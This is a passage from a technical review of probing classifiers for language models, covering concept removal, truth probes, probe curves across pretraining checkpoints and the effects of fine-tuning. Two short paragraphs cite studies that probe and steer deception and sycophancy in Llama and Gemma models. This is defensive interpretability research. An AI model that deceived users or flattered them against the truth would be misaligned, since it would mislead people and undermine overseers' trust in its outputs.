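Probes predicted phrase boundaries far better than guessing, yet deleting that information did not hurt the model's performance. Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of deletion (a rank correlation of about 0.09 in size, p = 0.87). This is weak evidence on its own, because with only six properties a rank correlation must reach almost 0.9 to be significant at the 5% level. The effects are also hard to compare, as they acknowledge, because the number of deleted directions ranged from 22 for the end of a phrase to 738 for dependency labels, in vectors of only 768 numbers. The result for phrase boundaries doesn't depend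 on comparing properties.

Whether BERT uses a property depends on the layer. When Elazar and colleagues hid a word and had BERT guess it from context, deleting information about phrase boundaries from the middle layers made its guesses somewhat worse. BERT may use a property in earlier layers and carry it to the last layer, where a probe can still detect it but BERT's guess no longer depends on it. Averages can also hide how much the effect of deleting a property varies between types of words. With the word hidden, deleting information about the 12 part-of-speech tags cut accuracy from 82% to 17% for determiners such as "the", but only from 43% to 34% for nouns.

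### How a removal test can mislead

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) object in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that these tests rely on a probe to find the right directions. If the property is correlated with the model's task, a probe may also use information about the task, even when the property's own directions would suffice for perfect accuracy. Deleting the probe's direction then damages the task information and can leave part of the property behind.

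An artificial example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model represents each film review with two numbers, one for sentiment and one for tense. Two past-tense reviews are at (1, 1) and (−1, 3), and two present-tense reviews are at (−1, −1) and (1, −3). A sentiment classifier uses only the sign of the first number and is always right. If a tense probe used only the second number, the nearest reviews would be 1 from its boundary. If it adds the two numbers instead, all four reviews are √2 ≈ 1.41 from the boundary. Many training methods favour the wider margin, so a probe trained this way learns the sum.

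Deleting that direction moves the reviews at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) to (0, 0), where the sentiment classifier has no information to classify them with. We would wrongly conclude from an amnesic test that the classifier had been using tense. The other two reviews move to (−2, 2) and (2, −2), so a probe can still read their tense. A second round deletes everything that is left.

Kumar and colleagues proved a general version of this for classifiers trained to maximise the margin, then looked for the problem in real models. They trained classifiers on data in which a property never varied, like the control datasets above, so the property could not help predict the label. A sound removal method should leave such a classifier's accuracy unchanged. In one test, the task was to detect contradictions and the property was the presence of negation words. Whenever contradictions and negation words were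 correlated in the data used for removal, nullspace projection eventually reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance.

The control that gives the labels back can detect some of the damage. In the example with four reviews, it would reveal the damage after the second round, because tense alone isn't enough to recover the sentiment. But if nearly all past-tense reviews were positive, the retrained component could predict most sentiments from tense, and the control would miss most of the damage.

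More precise removal methods solve part of the problem. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the BERT experiments. With nullspace projection, deleting random directions did more damage than deleting the property in two of the three, so those tests gave no evidence that BERT uses the property. They then tried mean projection and LEACE. For each label, mean projection deletes the direction from the average of all other words to the average of the words with that label. LEACE provably removes all linearly readable information about a property. For the 45 part-of-speech tags, accuracy fell from 94.1% to 65.4% with mean projection and 71.0% with LEACE, while deleting the same number of random directions had almost no effect. For dependency labels, accuracy fell to 79.5% with mean projection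 and 86.8% with LEACE, a much smaller drop than in the original experiment.

Mean projection would also work in the example, because the past-tense and present-tense reviews differ on average only in tense. If past-tense reviews were more often positive, the averages would differ in sentiment too. As long as sentiment helps to predict tense, any linear method that removes every linear clue to tense also changes the information about sentiment. The same caution applies to parts of speech, which are closely tied to the identity of the word BERT has to predict.

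Another option is to change a property's value instead of deleting it. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, compared the two approaches on BERT's choice between singular and plural verbs. They used separate probes to check whether each intervention had fully changed the subject's number and whether it had left another nearby noun's number unchanged. No method did both well at every layer, but switching singular to plural was far more reliable than deletion. The more reliable interventions also had larger effects on BERT's choice of verb, so a small effect may only mean that the intervention was poor. Canby and colleagues argue that the worst problems are specific to deletion. Their checks also rely on probes, although they trained these on data in which the two nouns' numbers were uncorrelated.

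Larger models present similar difficulties. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B while instructing the model to answer factual questions falsely. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that expresses a representation as a combination of a few of the thousands of features it has learned. Only 12 of the 100 features most aligned with the probe were also among the 100 to which the model's answer was most sensitive. On statements held out from the ranking, deleting features that ranked highly on both lists flipped 12.2% of answers. Deleting an equal number that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 8.5%, and deleting random ones flipped 1.0%. Part of the probe's direction therefore influenced the answers, but the probe's weights were a poor indicator of which part.

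The best direction for reading a property may also differ from the best one for changing behaviour. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) found that, in Llama-3.1-8B, logistic regression was better at detecting deception, while the difference between class averages was better at steering it. The pattern reversed for sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user's false belief. A steering attempt like Walsh and Barkett's may therefore fail because of the direction chosen.

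A model may also use information that a probe fails to find. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. Replacing middle-layer activations at an object's position changed the models' counts, although probes could read little about the count from those activations.

### When ease of extraction predicts use

Probing is more informative about what a model will use after fine-tuning. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned models to recognise grammatical sentences. In the training data, a target property, such as whether the verb agrees with its subject, always determined the correct label. A spurious property, such as whether the noun just before the verb is singular, usually accompanied it. They then added counterexamples, which were ungrammatical sentences with the spurious property,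 and recorded the smallest share of counterexamples in the training data that led the model to classify almost perfectly.

They measured how easy each property was to extract by its description length, using the online code of Voita and Titov. The ratio

(description length of the spurious property) / (description length of the target property)

is high when the target is relatively easy to extract. Across 20 datasets, its rank correlation with the share of counterexamples needed was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. The easier the target was to extract, the fewer counterexamples a model needed. When the target was easier than the spurious property, models learned to use it even without counterexamples.

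This is good evidence that ease of extraction matters for transfer. Unlike in ordinary probing, though, Lovering and colleagues let their classifiers change all the model's weights, so they measured how readily the whole model learns to detect a property, which is close to fine-tuning. They also note that they have not shown a causal link, which would require making a property easier to extract and checking whether fine-tuned models then use it more. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reports the same tendency when models learn from rewards instead of labelled examples.

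The prediction does not hold for a model that has already been fine-tuned. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) found that methods meant to stop models from relying on shortcuts, such as treating negation words as a sign of contradiction, made the shortcuts easier to extract from the models' representations. The models may still have come to depend on the shortcuts less, so easier extraction does not show that the training backfired.

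### Truthfulness probes and unfamiliar wording

Probes can often separate true statements from false ones, which has encouraged researchers to treat probes as a measure of what a model knows. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested whether this separation survives changes to the text that should not affect its meaning. They added typos and stray punctuation to the statements, put them in the word order of the *Star Wars* character Yoda, and translated them into French and Spanish. They also negated statements, which swaps true and false. They measured how unfamiliar each version was by its perplexity, which is high when a model gives a text low probability.

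On simple factual statements, probes on Llama 3.1 8B started with an AUC of at least 0.96 and generally did worse as perplexity rose. Haller and colleagues found declines across ten models from four families, at widely varying rates. On harder exam questions, the probes declined about as fast when the researchers kept only questions the model answered correctly in their original form.

A probe trained on ordinary statements might fail on altered ones because it learned the wrong pattern. Haller and colleagues ruled this out by training and testing new probes on each altered version. In earlier work, probes trained on ordinary statements failed on negated ones, but probes trained on negated statements did as well as those trained on the originals, so the earlier failure was due to the probes. Retrained probes still did worse on statements with typos or unusual word order, so the cause there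 lies in the model's representations. The model's own judgement, measured by the probabilities it gave to "true" and "false", also got worse.

The model may still know the facts. Its weights are the same whatever the wording, and it may still judge the original statement correctly. Unusual wording makes truth harder to detect at the statement's last token, the only one probed. Heavy typos may also remove information that even a person would need, such as the spelling of a name. Unfamiliarity isn't the whole explanation, because translation hurt the probes more than its small effect on perplexity would suggest. The results suggest that the model's access to a fact depends on wording. They provide little evidence about whether the model uses the direction that a truth probe finds, because Haller and colleagues did not intervene on it.

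The same effect could distort a study of transfer. Fine-tuning a model on film reviews makes their style more familiar to it, so a probe on reviews might improve even if the model had learned nothing new about the property the probe tests for.

### Interpreting a probe curve during training

When a probe's accuracy rises from one checkpoint to the next, the property has become easier to read from the model's representations. The model may have started to use it, may use it only later, or may never use it. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) found such a delay in versions of RoBERTa pretrained on different amounts of text. The models learned to represent useful linguistic properties early, but they needed far more pretraining data before they preferred those properties to superficial ones when fine-tuning examples supported both equally. A probe curve alone would have dated this change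 in preference too early.

Wang and colleagues compared probe curves across Pythia checkpoints with the sensitivity of the next-token loss to small changes in the representation. At each checkpoint, they calculated how much of this sensitivity lay along the probe's directions, correcting for the share expected from random directions and from a probe trained on control labels. In the third layer of the larger model, the share for parts of speech peaked early and then fell. The probe's selectivity did not fall with it, so the probe curve did not show that the loss had become less sensitive to these directions. The share remained above zero, so the model was not ignoring the information. However, sensitivity to small changes is weaker evidence that a model uses a property than the effect of deleting or switching that property.

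A training study that claims a model uses a property therefore needs an intervention at each checkpoint, with random directions as a control. Even then, the effect may grow partly because the probe gets better at finding the right directions, so the researcher should also check at each checkpoint how completely the intervention changed the property and what else it disturbed. Without these tests, the accuracy of Ravichander and colleagues' tense probe could rise during training even though the model's task gave it no reason to use tense.

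## Following linguistic properties through pretraining

Researchers can track a linguistic property through pretraining by repeating a probing study at a series of checkpoints with the same sentences, labels and type of probe. They usually train a new probe at each checkpoint and plot its score against the number of training steps.

The spacing of the checkpoints matters because much of the change happens very early. In *Subspace Chronicles*, Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023) used MultiBERTs, a public set of BERT models trained for 2 million steps from several random starting points. The scores for many properties had nearly reached their final level by step 20,000, the first public checkpoint after the start. The team therefore retrained the beginning of five runs and saved 29 earlier checkpoints of each.

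### Fixed and retrained probes

Retraining the probe at every checkpoint makes the results harder to compare, and so does reusing an old probe. Suppose a model represents each word with two numbers. At checkpoint A, the first number is 1 for nouns and −1 for verbs, and the second is 1 in texts about sport and −1 in texts about politics. Nouns and verbs are equally common in both kinds of text. A probe trained at A predicts "noun" whenever the first number is positive and is always right.

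By checkpoint B, the two numbers have swapped roles. A noun in a text about politics has moved from (1, −1) to (−1, 1), so the probe trained at A classifies it as a verb. That probe now gets nouns right only in texts about sport and verbs right only in texts about politics, so its accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing. A probe retrained at B uses the second number instead and is always right.

The fixed probe would also have fallen to 50% if the model had stopped distinguishing nouns from verbs, so its failure doesn't show whether the information moved or was lost. The retrained probe's perfect score rules out a total loss, but it would have scored the same if nothing had changed.

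Retraining the probe can also hide a partial loss. Suppose the representations at A had included a third number, 0.1 for nouns and −0.1 for verbs, which the probe from A hardly used. If the strong signal disappeared by B and the faint one survived, a retrained probe would use the faint one and still score 100%. Both scores at B would be the same as if the information had moved. Testing the probe from B on checkpoint A would distinguish the two cases, because the faint signal was already there.

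| Change between A and B | Probe from A, tested at B | Probe retrained at B | Probe from B, tested at A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The information moved to another axis | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| The strong signal disappeared and a faint one remained | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| All the information disappeared | 50% | 50% | no working probe |

Real changes are usually more gradual than a swap. If the direction that separates two classes turns by an angle θ towards a direction along which the representations barely vary, a fixed probe keeps cos θ of the distance between the classes. That is 87% at 30°, 50% at 60° and nothing at 90°. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found that the direction separating safe requests from unsafe ones turned by 17° to 35° between base models and models trained further from them.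 On the main test set, the AUC of probes carried over from the base models changed by −0.011 to +0.027, so a moderate rotation need not hurt a fixed probe.

Fixed probes can also remain predictive through much of pretraining. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026), probes trained at step 400,000 of an 8-billion-parameter Apertus model predicted its success on benchmark questions. They still had an AUC of 0.74 at the final checkpoint, more than 2 million steps later. However, step 400,000 comes well after the early phase in which representations change fastest.

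Comparing a fixed probe with a retrained one only partly explains why the fixed probe gets worse. Ravulapalli and Chadha ran both while a model learned to write code from rewards. The fixed probe's accuracy fell from 86.4% to 71.4%, and the retrained probe's fell to 79.2%. They caution that the gap between the two does not show how much of the decline comes from information moving within the model's representations and how much comes from information being lost.

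Müller-Eberstein and colleagues measured movement directly, by comparing the retrained probes with one another. A linear probe has a column of weights for each label, and together these columns span a subspace of the representation. Let Q_A and Q_B be matrices whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the subspaces at two checkpoints. If σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the singular values of Q_AᵀQ_B, the angles between the subspaces are

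θᵢ = arccos σᵢ.

The angle between two subspaces ranges from 0° if they are identical to 90° if they are perpendicular, as in the swap. Across nine tasks, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues found angles of around 45° from one checkpoint to the next between steps 1,000 and 10,000, falling to between 5° and 20° by the end of training. The subspaces kept turning even where the probes' scores had levelled off. Some of this turning may come from fitting the probes, since two probes trained on the same checkpoint would also differ a little. The angles between runs with different random starting points exceeded 80° at the same step, although the scores differed only slightly, so a probe from one run would be of little use in another.

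### Part of speech comes early

Saphra and Lopez (2018), in *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, avoided the choice between fixed and retrained probes by comparing whole networks. They trained a two-layer LSTM language model on 227 million tokens of Wikipedia and saved it after each of 50 passes. They also trained separate LSTMs to predict a label for the next word, such as its part of speech, semantic category or topic. The topic label was which of 100 Wikipedia articles the word came from. They reasoned that if the language model encodes a category, its representations should resemble those of a network trained to predict it.

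Two networks can't be compared neuron by neuron, because the fifth neuron in one has no special relation to the fifth in the other. Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) is a method for comparing networks despite this.

1. Run both networks on the same words and store the representations in two matrices, with one row per word.
2. In each matrix, keep only the directions needed to account for 99% of the variance, and treat the rest as noise.
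3. Find a weighted sum of the numbers in one representation and a weighted sum of the numbers in the other that correlate as strongly as possible across the words. Then find the next such pair, uncorrelated with those already found, and continue.
4. Average the correlations.

*SVCCA* (2017), which introduced the method, defines the similarity of two layers as

ρ̄ = (1/m) Σ ρᵢ,

where ρᵢ is the correlation of the i-th pair and m is the size of the smaller layer. In the example with nouns and verbs, swapping the two numbers leaves the similarity at 1, because the weighted sums can undo the swap. If the model instead replaced the noun–verb signal with something unrelated, the topic signal would still match perfectly and nothing else would, so the similarity would be 0.5. SVCCA therefore ignores movement and registers loss. It doesn't identify what was lost, which is why Saphra and Lopez needed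 taggers, and hence labels. In practice, similarities stay well below 1. Their language model reached only about 0.64 when they compared it with a copy trained from a different random start.

In the recurrent layers, the language model was most similar to the part-of-speech tagger and least similar to the topic tagger. Its similarity to the topic tagger also took longest to settle, and early in training it was lower than the similarity to a tagger trained on shuffled topic labels. Saphra and Lopez suggest that the model first discards the wider context needed to recognise a topic and later learns to retain more of it.

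They also tried ordinary probes, whose curves stayed almost flat while the language model's predictions improved, and concluded that probes are ineffective for studying learning. That conclusion was too sweeping, because they took their first measurement after a full pass through the training text and might have missed an early rise. They also used a probe with a nonlinear layer, and suspected that such probes may succeed by memorising the most frequent tag for each word.

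Later studies with more checkpoints found steep learning curves. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Probing Across Time*, trained their own copy of RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, for a million steps and tested about 62 checkpoints. On linguistic properties such as part of speech, 97% of the improvement in the linear probes' average score came within the first 20% of training. Learning was equally fast or faster on many tests that used no trained probe and compared the probabilities of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The model took longer to learn facts and common sense, and on most of those tests it needed more than half of training to reach 97% of its best score. Some reasoning skills never developed. On one test, which asked whether something is always, sometimes or never true, the model did best before any training. The order of learning largely held when Liu and colleagues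 changed the training text.

In the MultiBERTs runs, scores for parts of speech rose steeply between steps 1,000 and 10,000. By step 10,000, or 0.5% of training, they had passed 90% of their final level. Untrained models already scored above 60%, however, so passing this threshold took less than 90% of the total improvement. For example, a model that starts at 60% and ends at 95% passes it after 73% of its improvement. Description length continued to shorten after the scores had flattened, and recognition of nouns kept improving after most other parts of speech had levelled off. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues think nouns improve for longer because they are an open class, which the model keeps adding to as new words appear in training.

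The order in which properties appear also depends on the test sentences. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) probed an OLMo-2 model with 1 billion weights at 37 early checkpoints. The table shows when each probe's average accuracy first reached 70%, alongside the accuracy of a simple classifier that only counted words.

| What the probe had to distinguish | Step at which it reached 70% | Accuracy from word counts |
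|---|---|---|
| Sentences with and without a morally loaded word | 1,000 | 86% |
| Positive and negative sentences | 2,000 | 80% |
| Actions whose morality depends on context | 5,000 | 63% |
| Grammatical and ungrammatical sentences | 6,000 | 59% |

The probe succeeded earlier when the words alone made the sentences easier to tell apart. Part of speech is easy to guess from the word, so some of its lead over other properties may come from the ease of the task rather than the order in which a model learns.

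### Word identity and inflection

In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) show how much a conclusion about learning can depend on the measure. They probed 25 models, from BERT to recent models with up to 8 billion weights, for a word's lexeme (its dictionary form, which is "walk" for both "walk" and "walked") and its inflection (such as plural or past tense). They used text in six languages, took the representation of each word's last token at every layer, and trained both a ridge regression and a small perceptron on these representations.

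In the finished models, probes identified inflection accurately at every depth but identified lexemes less accurately in later layers. In Pythia-6.9B, the linear probe's accuracy on English lexemes fell from 98.0% at the start of the network to 77.2% at the end, while its accuracy on inflection went from 94.2% to 95.3%. The decline was largest in Turkish, where average lexeme accuracy fell from about 95% to 25%. Li and Subramani note that the two tasks are not equally hard, because there are far more lexemes than inflections and most errors involve rare words.

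The perceptron was less selective than the linear probe, as in Hewitt and Liang's experiments, but was often more accurate on lexemes. Li and Subramani also changed inflections by adding the difference between two class averages to a word's representation. They checked the result with a probe rather than the model's output, so the test doesn't show that the model uses that difference.

They then repeated the analysis on English at checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, from step 5,000 to 734,000, and of Pythia-6.9B, from step 1 to 111,000. The results were similar in both models:

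| Property | Accuracy during pretraining | Selectivity during pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Inflection | High from the first checkpoint, with slight improvement | Rises quickly, then stays level |
| Lexeme | Highest early, then falls | Rises gradually, especially in middle and late layers |

Selectivity rises whenever accuracy on the control labels falls faster than accuracy on the real ones, so it can rise during pretraining even as accuracy falls. A researcher who plotted only accuracy would conclude that pretraining gradually erodes information about word identity, while one who plotted only selectivity would conclude that the model keeps learning it. The study gives exact figures for the same effect across the layers of another model, DeBERTa-v3-Large. Between the start of the network and a quarter of the way through, lexeme accuracy fell from 91.4% to 80.5%. Control accuracy fell further,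 from 85.2% to 62.2%, so selectivity rose from 6.2 to 18.3 points.

Lexeme selectivity is hard to interpret because the control task is so similar to the real one. A word form nearly always determines its lexeme, just as it determines its random control label, so a probe that recognises the form can memorise either. The real task's one advantage is that "walk" and "walked" share a label, so rising selectivity may mean that the model has begun to represent forms of the same lexeme more alike. Li and Subramani think the model moves away from the exact identity of words during training. Their explanation fits both curves and doesn't require the model to have forgotten any words.

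The claim that inflection is stable early also needs qualifying. The first Pythia checkpoint comes after a single training step, when the weights are still almost random, so high accuracy there can't come from learning. The quick rise in selectivity is better evidence, but accuracy hardly changed, so the rise must have come mainly from falling control accuracy. Early in training, individual word forms became harder for the probe to memorise, while it could still predict inflection.

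The models' outputs provide stronger evidence that they learn inflection early. Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, compared the probabilities of correct and incorrect continuations, such as "books." and "book." after "I love". In Pythia models, the probability of the correct form had begun to climb by about 100 million tokens. The preference for it levelled off between 1 and 10 billion of the 300 billion training tokens, with the correct form roughly 30 times as likely. In *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), a smaller Pythia model's accuracy on pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences rose from near chance to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens.

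Shirin Abkenar and colleagues also conclude that models learn inflection before meaning, but their evidence for this is weaker. They date the learning of meaning by the cosine similarity between a word's vector at each checkpoint and its vector at the last one. This similarity settles only after 100 billion tokens. The measure has the same weakness as a fixed probe. If all the vectors rotated together, their similarity to the final vectors would be low even though the relations between the words, and so perhaps their meanings, were already in place.

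In another reversal, Reblitz-Richardson found that representations seemed to become much more fragile during training, but that most of this effect disappeared when he accounted for the size of the activations. Accuracy on morally loaded words had levelled off at about 95% by step 4,000, so he looked for a measure that would continue to change. He added random noise to the representations and recorded how much it took to bring a probe's accuracy below 60%. The average amount fell from 18.3 at step 4,000 to 4.7 at step 36,000. The same amount of noise does more damage when activations are small, and once he scaled the noise to the size of the activations in each layer, the trend was nearly flat.

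### How far labels limit a probe curve

The second premise of the 2020 argument was that a probe finds only a property that somebody chose in advance and labelled, and that the labels may fail in a new domain. Researchers can still follow such a property through stages of training that involve no labels. RoBERTa, Pythia and the LSTM of Saphra and Lopez all learned from plain text, and the researchers needed labels only for their probes and taggers.

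The concern about new domains applies mainly to text that nobody has annotated. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues trained part-of-speech probes on news and magazines and tested them on annotated conversations and web pages. Scores were generally lower on the new text, but they rose steeply at the same point in training.

Choosing properties in advance also lets researchers compare separate runs using the same labels, even when the directions inside the models are unrelated. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) probed 50 Pythia runs, ten at each of five sizes, for seven properties. Most scores rose between steps 1,000 and 10,000, and the curves for different model sizes had an average correlation of 0.99. That figure somewhat overstates the agreement, because van der Wal and colleagues joined the curves for all seven properties before correlating them, which raises the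 correlation if some properties are always easier than others. Still, the timing was similar across sizes and random starts, which researchers could not have established by describing each run in its own terms.

Labels also let later researchers test a claim. The finding that networks learn part of speech early has held up in LSTMs, BERT and Pythia, but the finding that they learn topic late has held up less well. In the MultiBERTs runs, probes for topic levelled off about as early as those for part of speech. The two studies used different networks, measures and definitions of topic, so this result doesn't cleanly refute the earlier one, but it shows that a hypothesis stated in terms of labels can fail. Rethmeier and colleagues themselves used labels to confirm that their network learned parts of speech early. They tagged its input and compared how often each tag occurred with how strongly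 the network responded to it.

Probing classifiers can only detect properties that their labels cover. The improvement in nouns, for example, was visible only because the label set had a category for them. Researchers can look for other patterns with methods that track learned features without labels, but they then have to work out what each feature responds to.

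## Probing after fine-tuning and continual training

After further training, a model may stop giving an answer it used to give, either because it has lost the underlying information or because it still holds the information but doesn't express it. Checking both the model's output and whether a probe can recover the information can distinguish these cases.

### Four combinations of decodable and expressed

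In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) observed three of the four possible combinations in a single training run. They trained small transformers on an artificial grammar with six interchangeable ways to write each symbol, much like synonyms. They then removed three of the six from the training data and continued training.

Initially, about half of the choices in the model's generated sequences were ones the researchers had deleted, but this share soon fell almost to zero. Even then, replacing a permitted expression in the input with a deleted synonym hardly changed the model's representation, and the model could still use deleted expressions to predict what came next. The synonyms' representations diverged only after orders of magnitude more training, and the predictions then got worse.

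When a model's output shows something that a probe can't read, the cause is usually a limit of the probe. For instance, probes could read little about the number of objects from middle-layer activations in image models that count. As Braun (2026) notes in *Excess Separability*, a failed linear probe shows only that a property isn't linearly decodable at the chosen point. If a language model reliably produces the right token, linear probes can't fail at every point, because the model's output layer is itself a linear classifier. It computes each token's score as a weighted sum of the numbers in the last representation.

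| Decodable | Expressed | Example | Name for the outcome, if both were true before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The grammar model before the second stage | Retention |
| Yes | No | The same model soon after the deletion | Suppression, or loss of access |
| No | Yes | Image models that count, probed in a middle layer | Failure of the probe |
| No | No | The grammar model after very long training | Forgetting, unless a better test recovers the information |

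Only the last outcome should be called forgetting, though many studies use the word for any drop in performance. The cause of a drop matters to anyone who wants to repair the model or hopes that fine-tuning has removed a dangerous ability, though it may not matter to someone who just needs correct answers. In the grammar experiments, the time to suppression was inversely proportional to the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update. The time until the representations faded was inversely proportional to the square of the learning rate. Halving the learning rate would therefore double the time to suppression and quadruple the time until the representations faded. Luo and colleagues saw a similar delay in a model pretrained on two languages and fine-tuned on one.

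Information can also be decodable but not expressed because the model is still learning. In *Learning to Read Out* (2026), a probe could detect whether a subject was singular or plural from an early Pythia checkpoint before the model's output reflected it. The probe and the output layer read the representation along different directions. In a smaller Pythia model, applying the output layer from step 1,000 to the representations from step 256 reduced the loss on Wikipedia text by 1.50 nats, which corresponds to making the correct token about 4.5 times as probable. A single checkpoint therefore can't show whether the model is learning to express the information or losing it.

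### Linguistic properties after fine-tuning

The first studies of fine-tuned models tested whether BERT loses information about grammar. In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned separate copies of BERT to decide whether one sentence follows from another, to find the answer to a question in a passage, and to identify grammatical relations between words (parsing). They then trained small neural networks as probes for eight properties. The table shows pretrained BERT's F1 scores for four of them, and the other columns show the difference from those scores in points.

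| Property | Pretrained BERT | Untrained BERT | After inference | After question answering | After parsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.5 | −13.6 | −0.2 | −1.5 | −0.2 |
| Type of phrase | 84.4 | −12.9 | −2.2 | +0.1 | +4.4 |
| Semantic role (who did what to whom) | 92.9 | −15.0 | −0.4 | −2.9 | −0.5 |
| Relation between two entities | 79.5 | −40.5 | −0.8 | −0.4 | −2.5 |

Merchant and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning did not cause catastrophic forgetting. Results varied by about 0.7 points across repeated fine-tuning runs, so the largest drops are probably real, but those drops are small compared with the gap to an untrained network.

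They also called supervised probes "highly targeted", since a probe can learn to ignore everything except the property it is trained to predict. To look for other changes, they compared the models without using labels. They took 5,000 tokens, computed the similarity between the representations of every pair in each model, and correlated the results from the original and fine-tuned models. After fine-tuning on natural language inference, the correlation was still 0.84 in the second-to-last layer. Question answering mainly changed the layers above the seventh, while parsing changed the network from the fourth or fifth layer upwards.

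When models were fine-tuned on inference or question answering, their representations changed much more on text from the fine-tuning task than on Wikipedia sentences. Probes usually need text that is already annotated, which rarely comes from the fine-tuning task. The small drops in the table may therefore understate the changes on the task's text.

In *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge* (2020), Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues found that even a clear change in a probe's accuracy may not reflect a change in linguistic knowledge. They trained 390 probes on pretrained and fine-tuned versions of BERT, RoBERTa and the related model ALBERT. One task was to recognise sentences with two neighbouring words in the wrong order.

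A sentence-level probe takes one vector per sentence as input. Mosbach and colleagues used either the representation of a special first token, which the models also use for classification, or the mean over all tokens. The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy on the word-order task after fine-tuning, for the upper half of each network.

| Model | Fine-tuned on grammaticality: first token | Fine-tuned on grammaticality: mean | Fine-tuned on sentiment: first token | Fine-tuned on sentiment: mean |
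|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | +4.7 | +1.5 | −4.6 | −3.2 |
| RoBERTa | +5.4 | +1.7 | −7.2 | −4.9 |
| ALBERT | +3.4 | +0.7 | −5.2 | −2.7 |

Fine-tuning on grammaticality improved word-order probing results for the first token, but the gains nearly disappeared when the probe used the mean of all the tokens. Even after fine-tuning, the first token rarely did better than the mean had in the pretrained model. Much of the information was already spread across the sentence, and fine-tuning seems to have gathered it in the first token. Consistent with this, the first token's attention in RoBERTa became more widely spread in the last three layers. A researcher who probed only the first token might wrongly conclude that fine-tuning had taught the models about word order.

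The losses after sentiment training are harder to explain, because they appear with both kinds of vector. Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether the information was gone or just no longer linearly readable. When they attached the original word-prediction layer to the fine-tuned networks, it predicted words less well, especially after sentiment training. But that layer works like a fixed probe, so its worse predictions don't show that the information is gone.

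Durrani, Sajjad and Dalvi (2021), in *How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?*, found much larger losses in other models. They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet on six tasks and trained linear probes on every layer for part of speech, phrase boundaries and a set of semantic tags. In BERT, the probes' accuracy was generally stable up to layer 9. In the other two models it began to fall at layer 5, and the drop eventually exceeded 35% in RoBERTa and 70% in XLNet.

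These figures are for the upper layers. In the lower layers, probe accuracy after fine-tuning stayed within 2% of its value before fine-tuning, so the networks as a whole had not lost the information, but a linear probe could no longer read it from the upper layers.

Durrani and colleagues also found that linguistic properties survived in higher layers after training on three of the tasks but faded after training on sentiment, inference and matching questions to answers. They suggest that the first three tasks rely more on linguistic knowledge. The amount of training could also explain the difference. The tasks where the properties faded have at least 67,000 training examples each, while the others have fewer than 6,000 each. With the same settings for every task, more examples mean more weight updates. Separating the two explanations would require training on equally large samples.

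### A test on molecules

*Probing Chemical Language Models* (Karnysheva, Klakow and Lee, 2026) studied models that read molecules written as strings of characters. Software can determine from a molecule's structure whether it contains, for example, a ring or an acid group. Labelling molecules this way avoids two of Rethmeier and colleagues' criticisms of probes: that annotation is expensive and that it becomes unreliable in a new domain. The researchers still had to choose in advance which 78 substructures to probe for.

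They probed eight pretrained models and six randomly initialised ones. The untrained models already did well on rings, probably because the notation uses lowercase letters for the atoms in certain rings. As with parts of speech, some of what a probe detects comes straight from the input.

They then fine-tuned the models to predict how readily a molecule dissolves in fat or in water. Probe scores changed more for substructures that chemists consider relevant to these properties than for others. For example, carboxylic acid groups, which make molecules much less soluble in fat, generally became easier to detect after training on solubility in fat. This is good evidence that fine-tuning changes representations selectively and that a well-chosen list of labels can reveal the pattern. However, the probes read only the first token, so information that fine-tuning moved there from other tokens could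 be mistaken for new knowledge, as in the study of word order.

Karnysheva and colleagues gave some models extra pretraining on molecules containing substructures that the probes had detected poorly. Probe scores improved, but the models' predictions of solubility in fat did not always improve.

### How models acquire new facts

Some questions about probing are easier to answer when the probe predicts facts rather than grammar. A probe for grammar can succeed on an untrained network because the sentence itself contains the evidence. But the question "Where was James Zhu born?" doesn't contain its answer. If a probe trained on other people can predict his birthplace from the model's representations, and nobody could guess it from his name, the information must come from the model's weights.

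Studies of how models acquire facts usually measure output probabilities instead of training a classifier. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) resumed pretraining OLMo models from intermediate checkpoints and inserted 120 invented passages, including one about a government of Mars. In one condition, they trained the model on each passage ten times, 100 steps apart. In another they used paraphrases, and in a third they used each passage only once.

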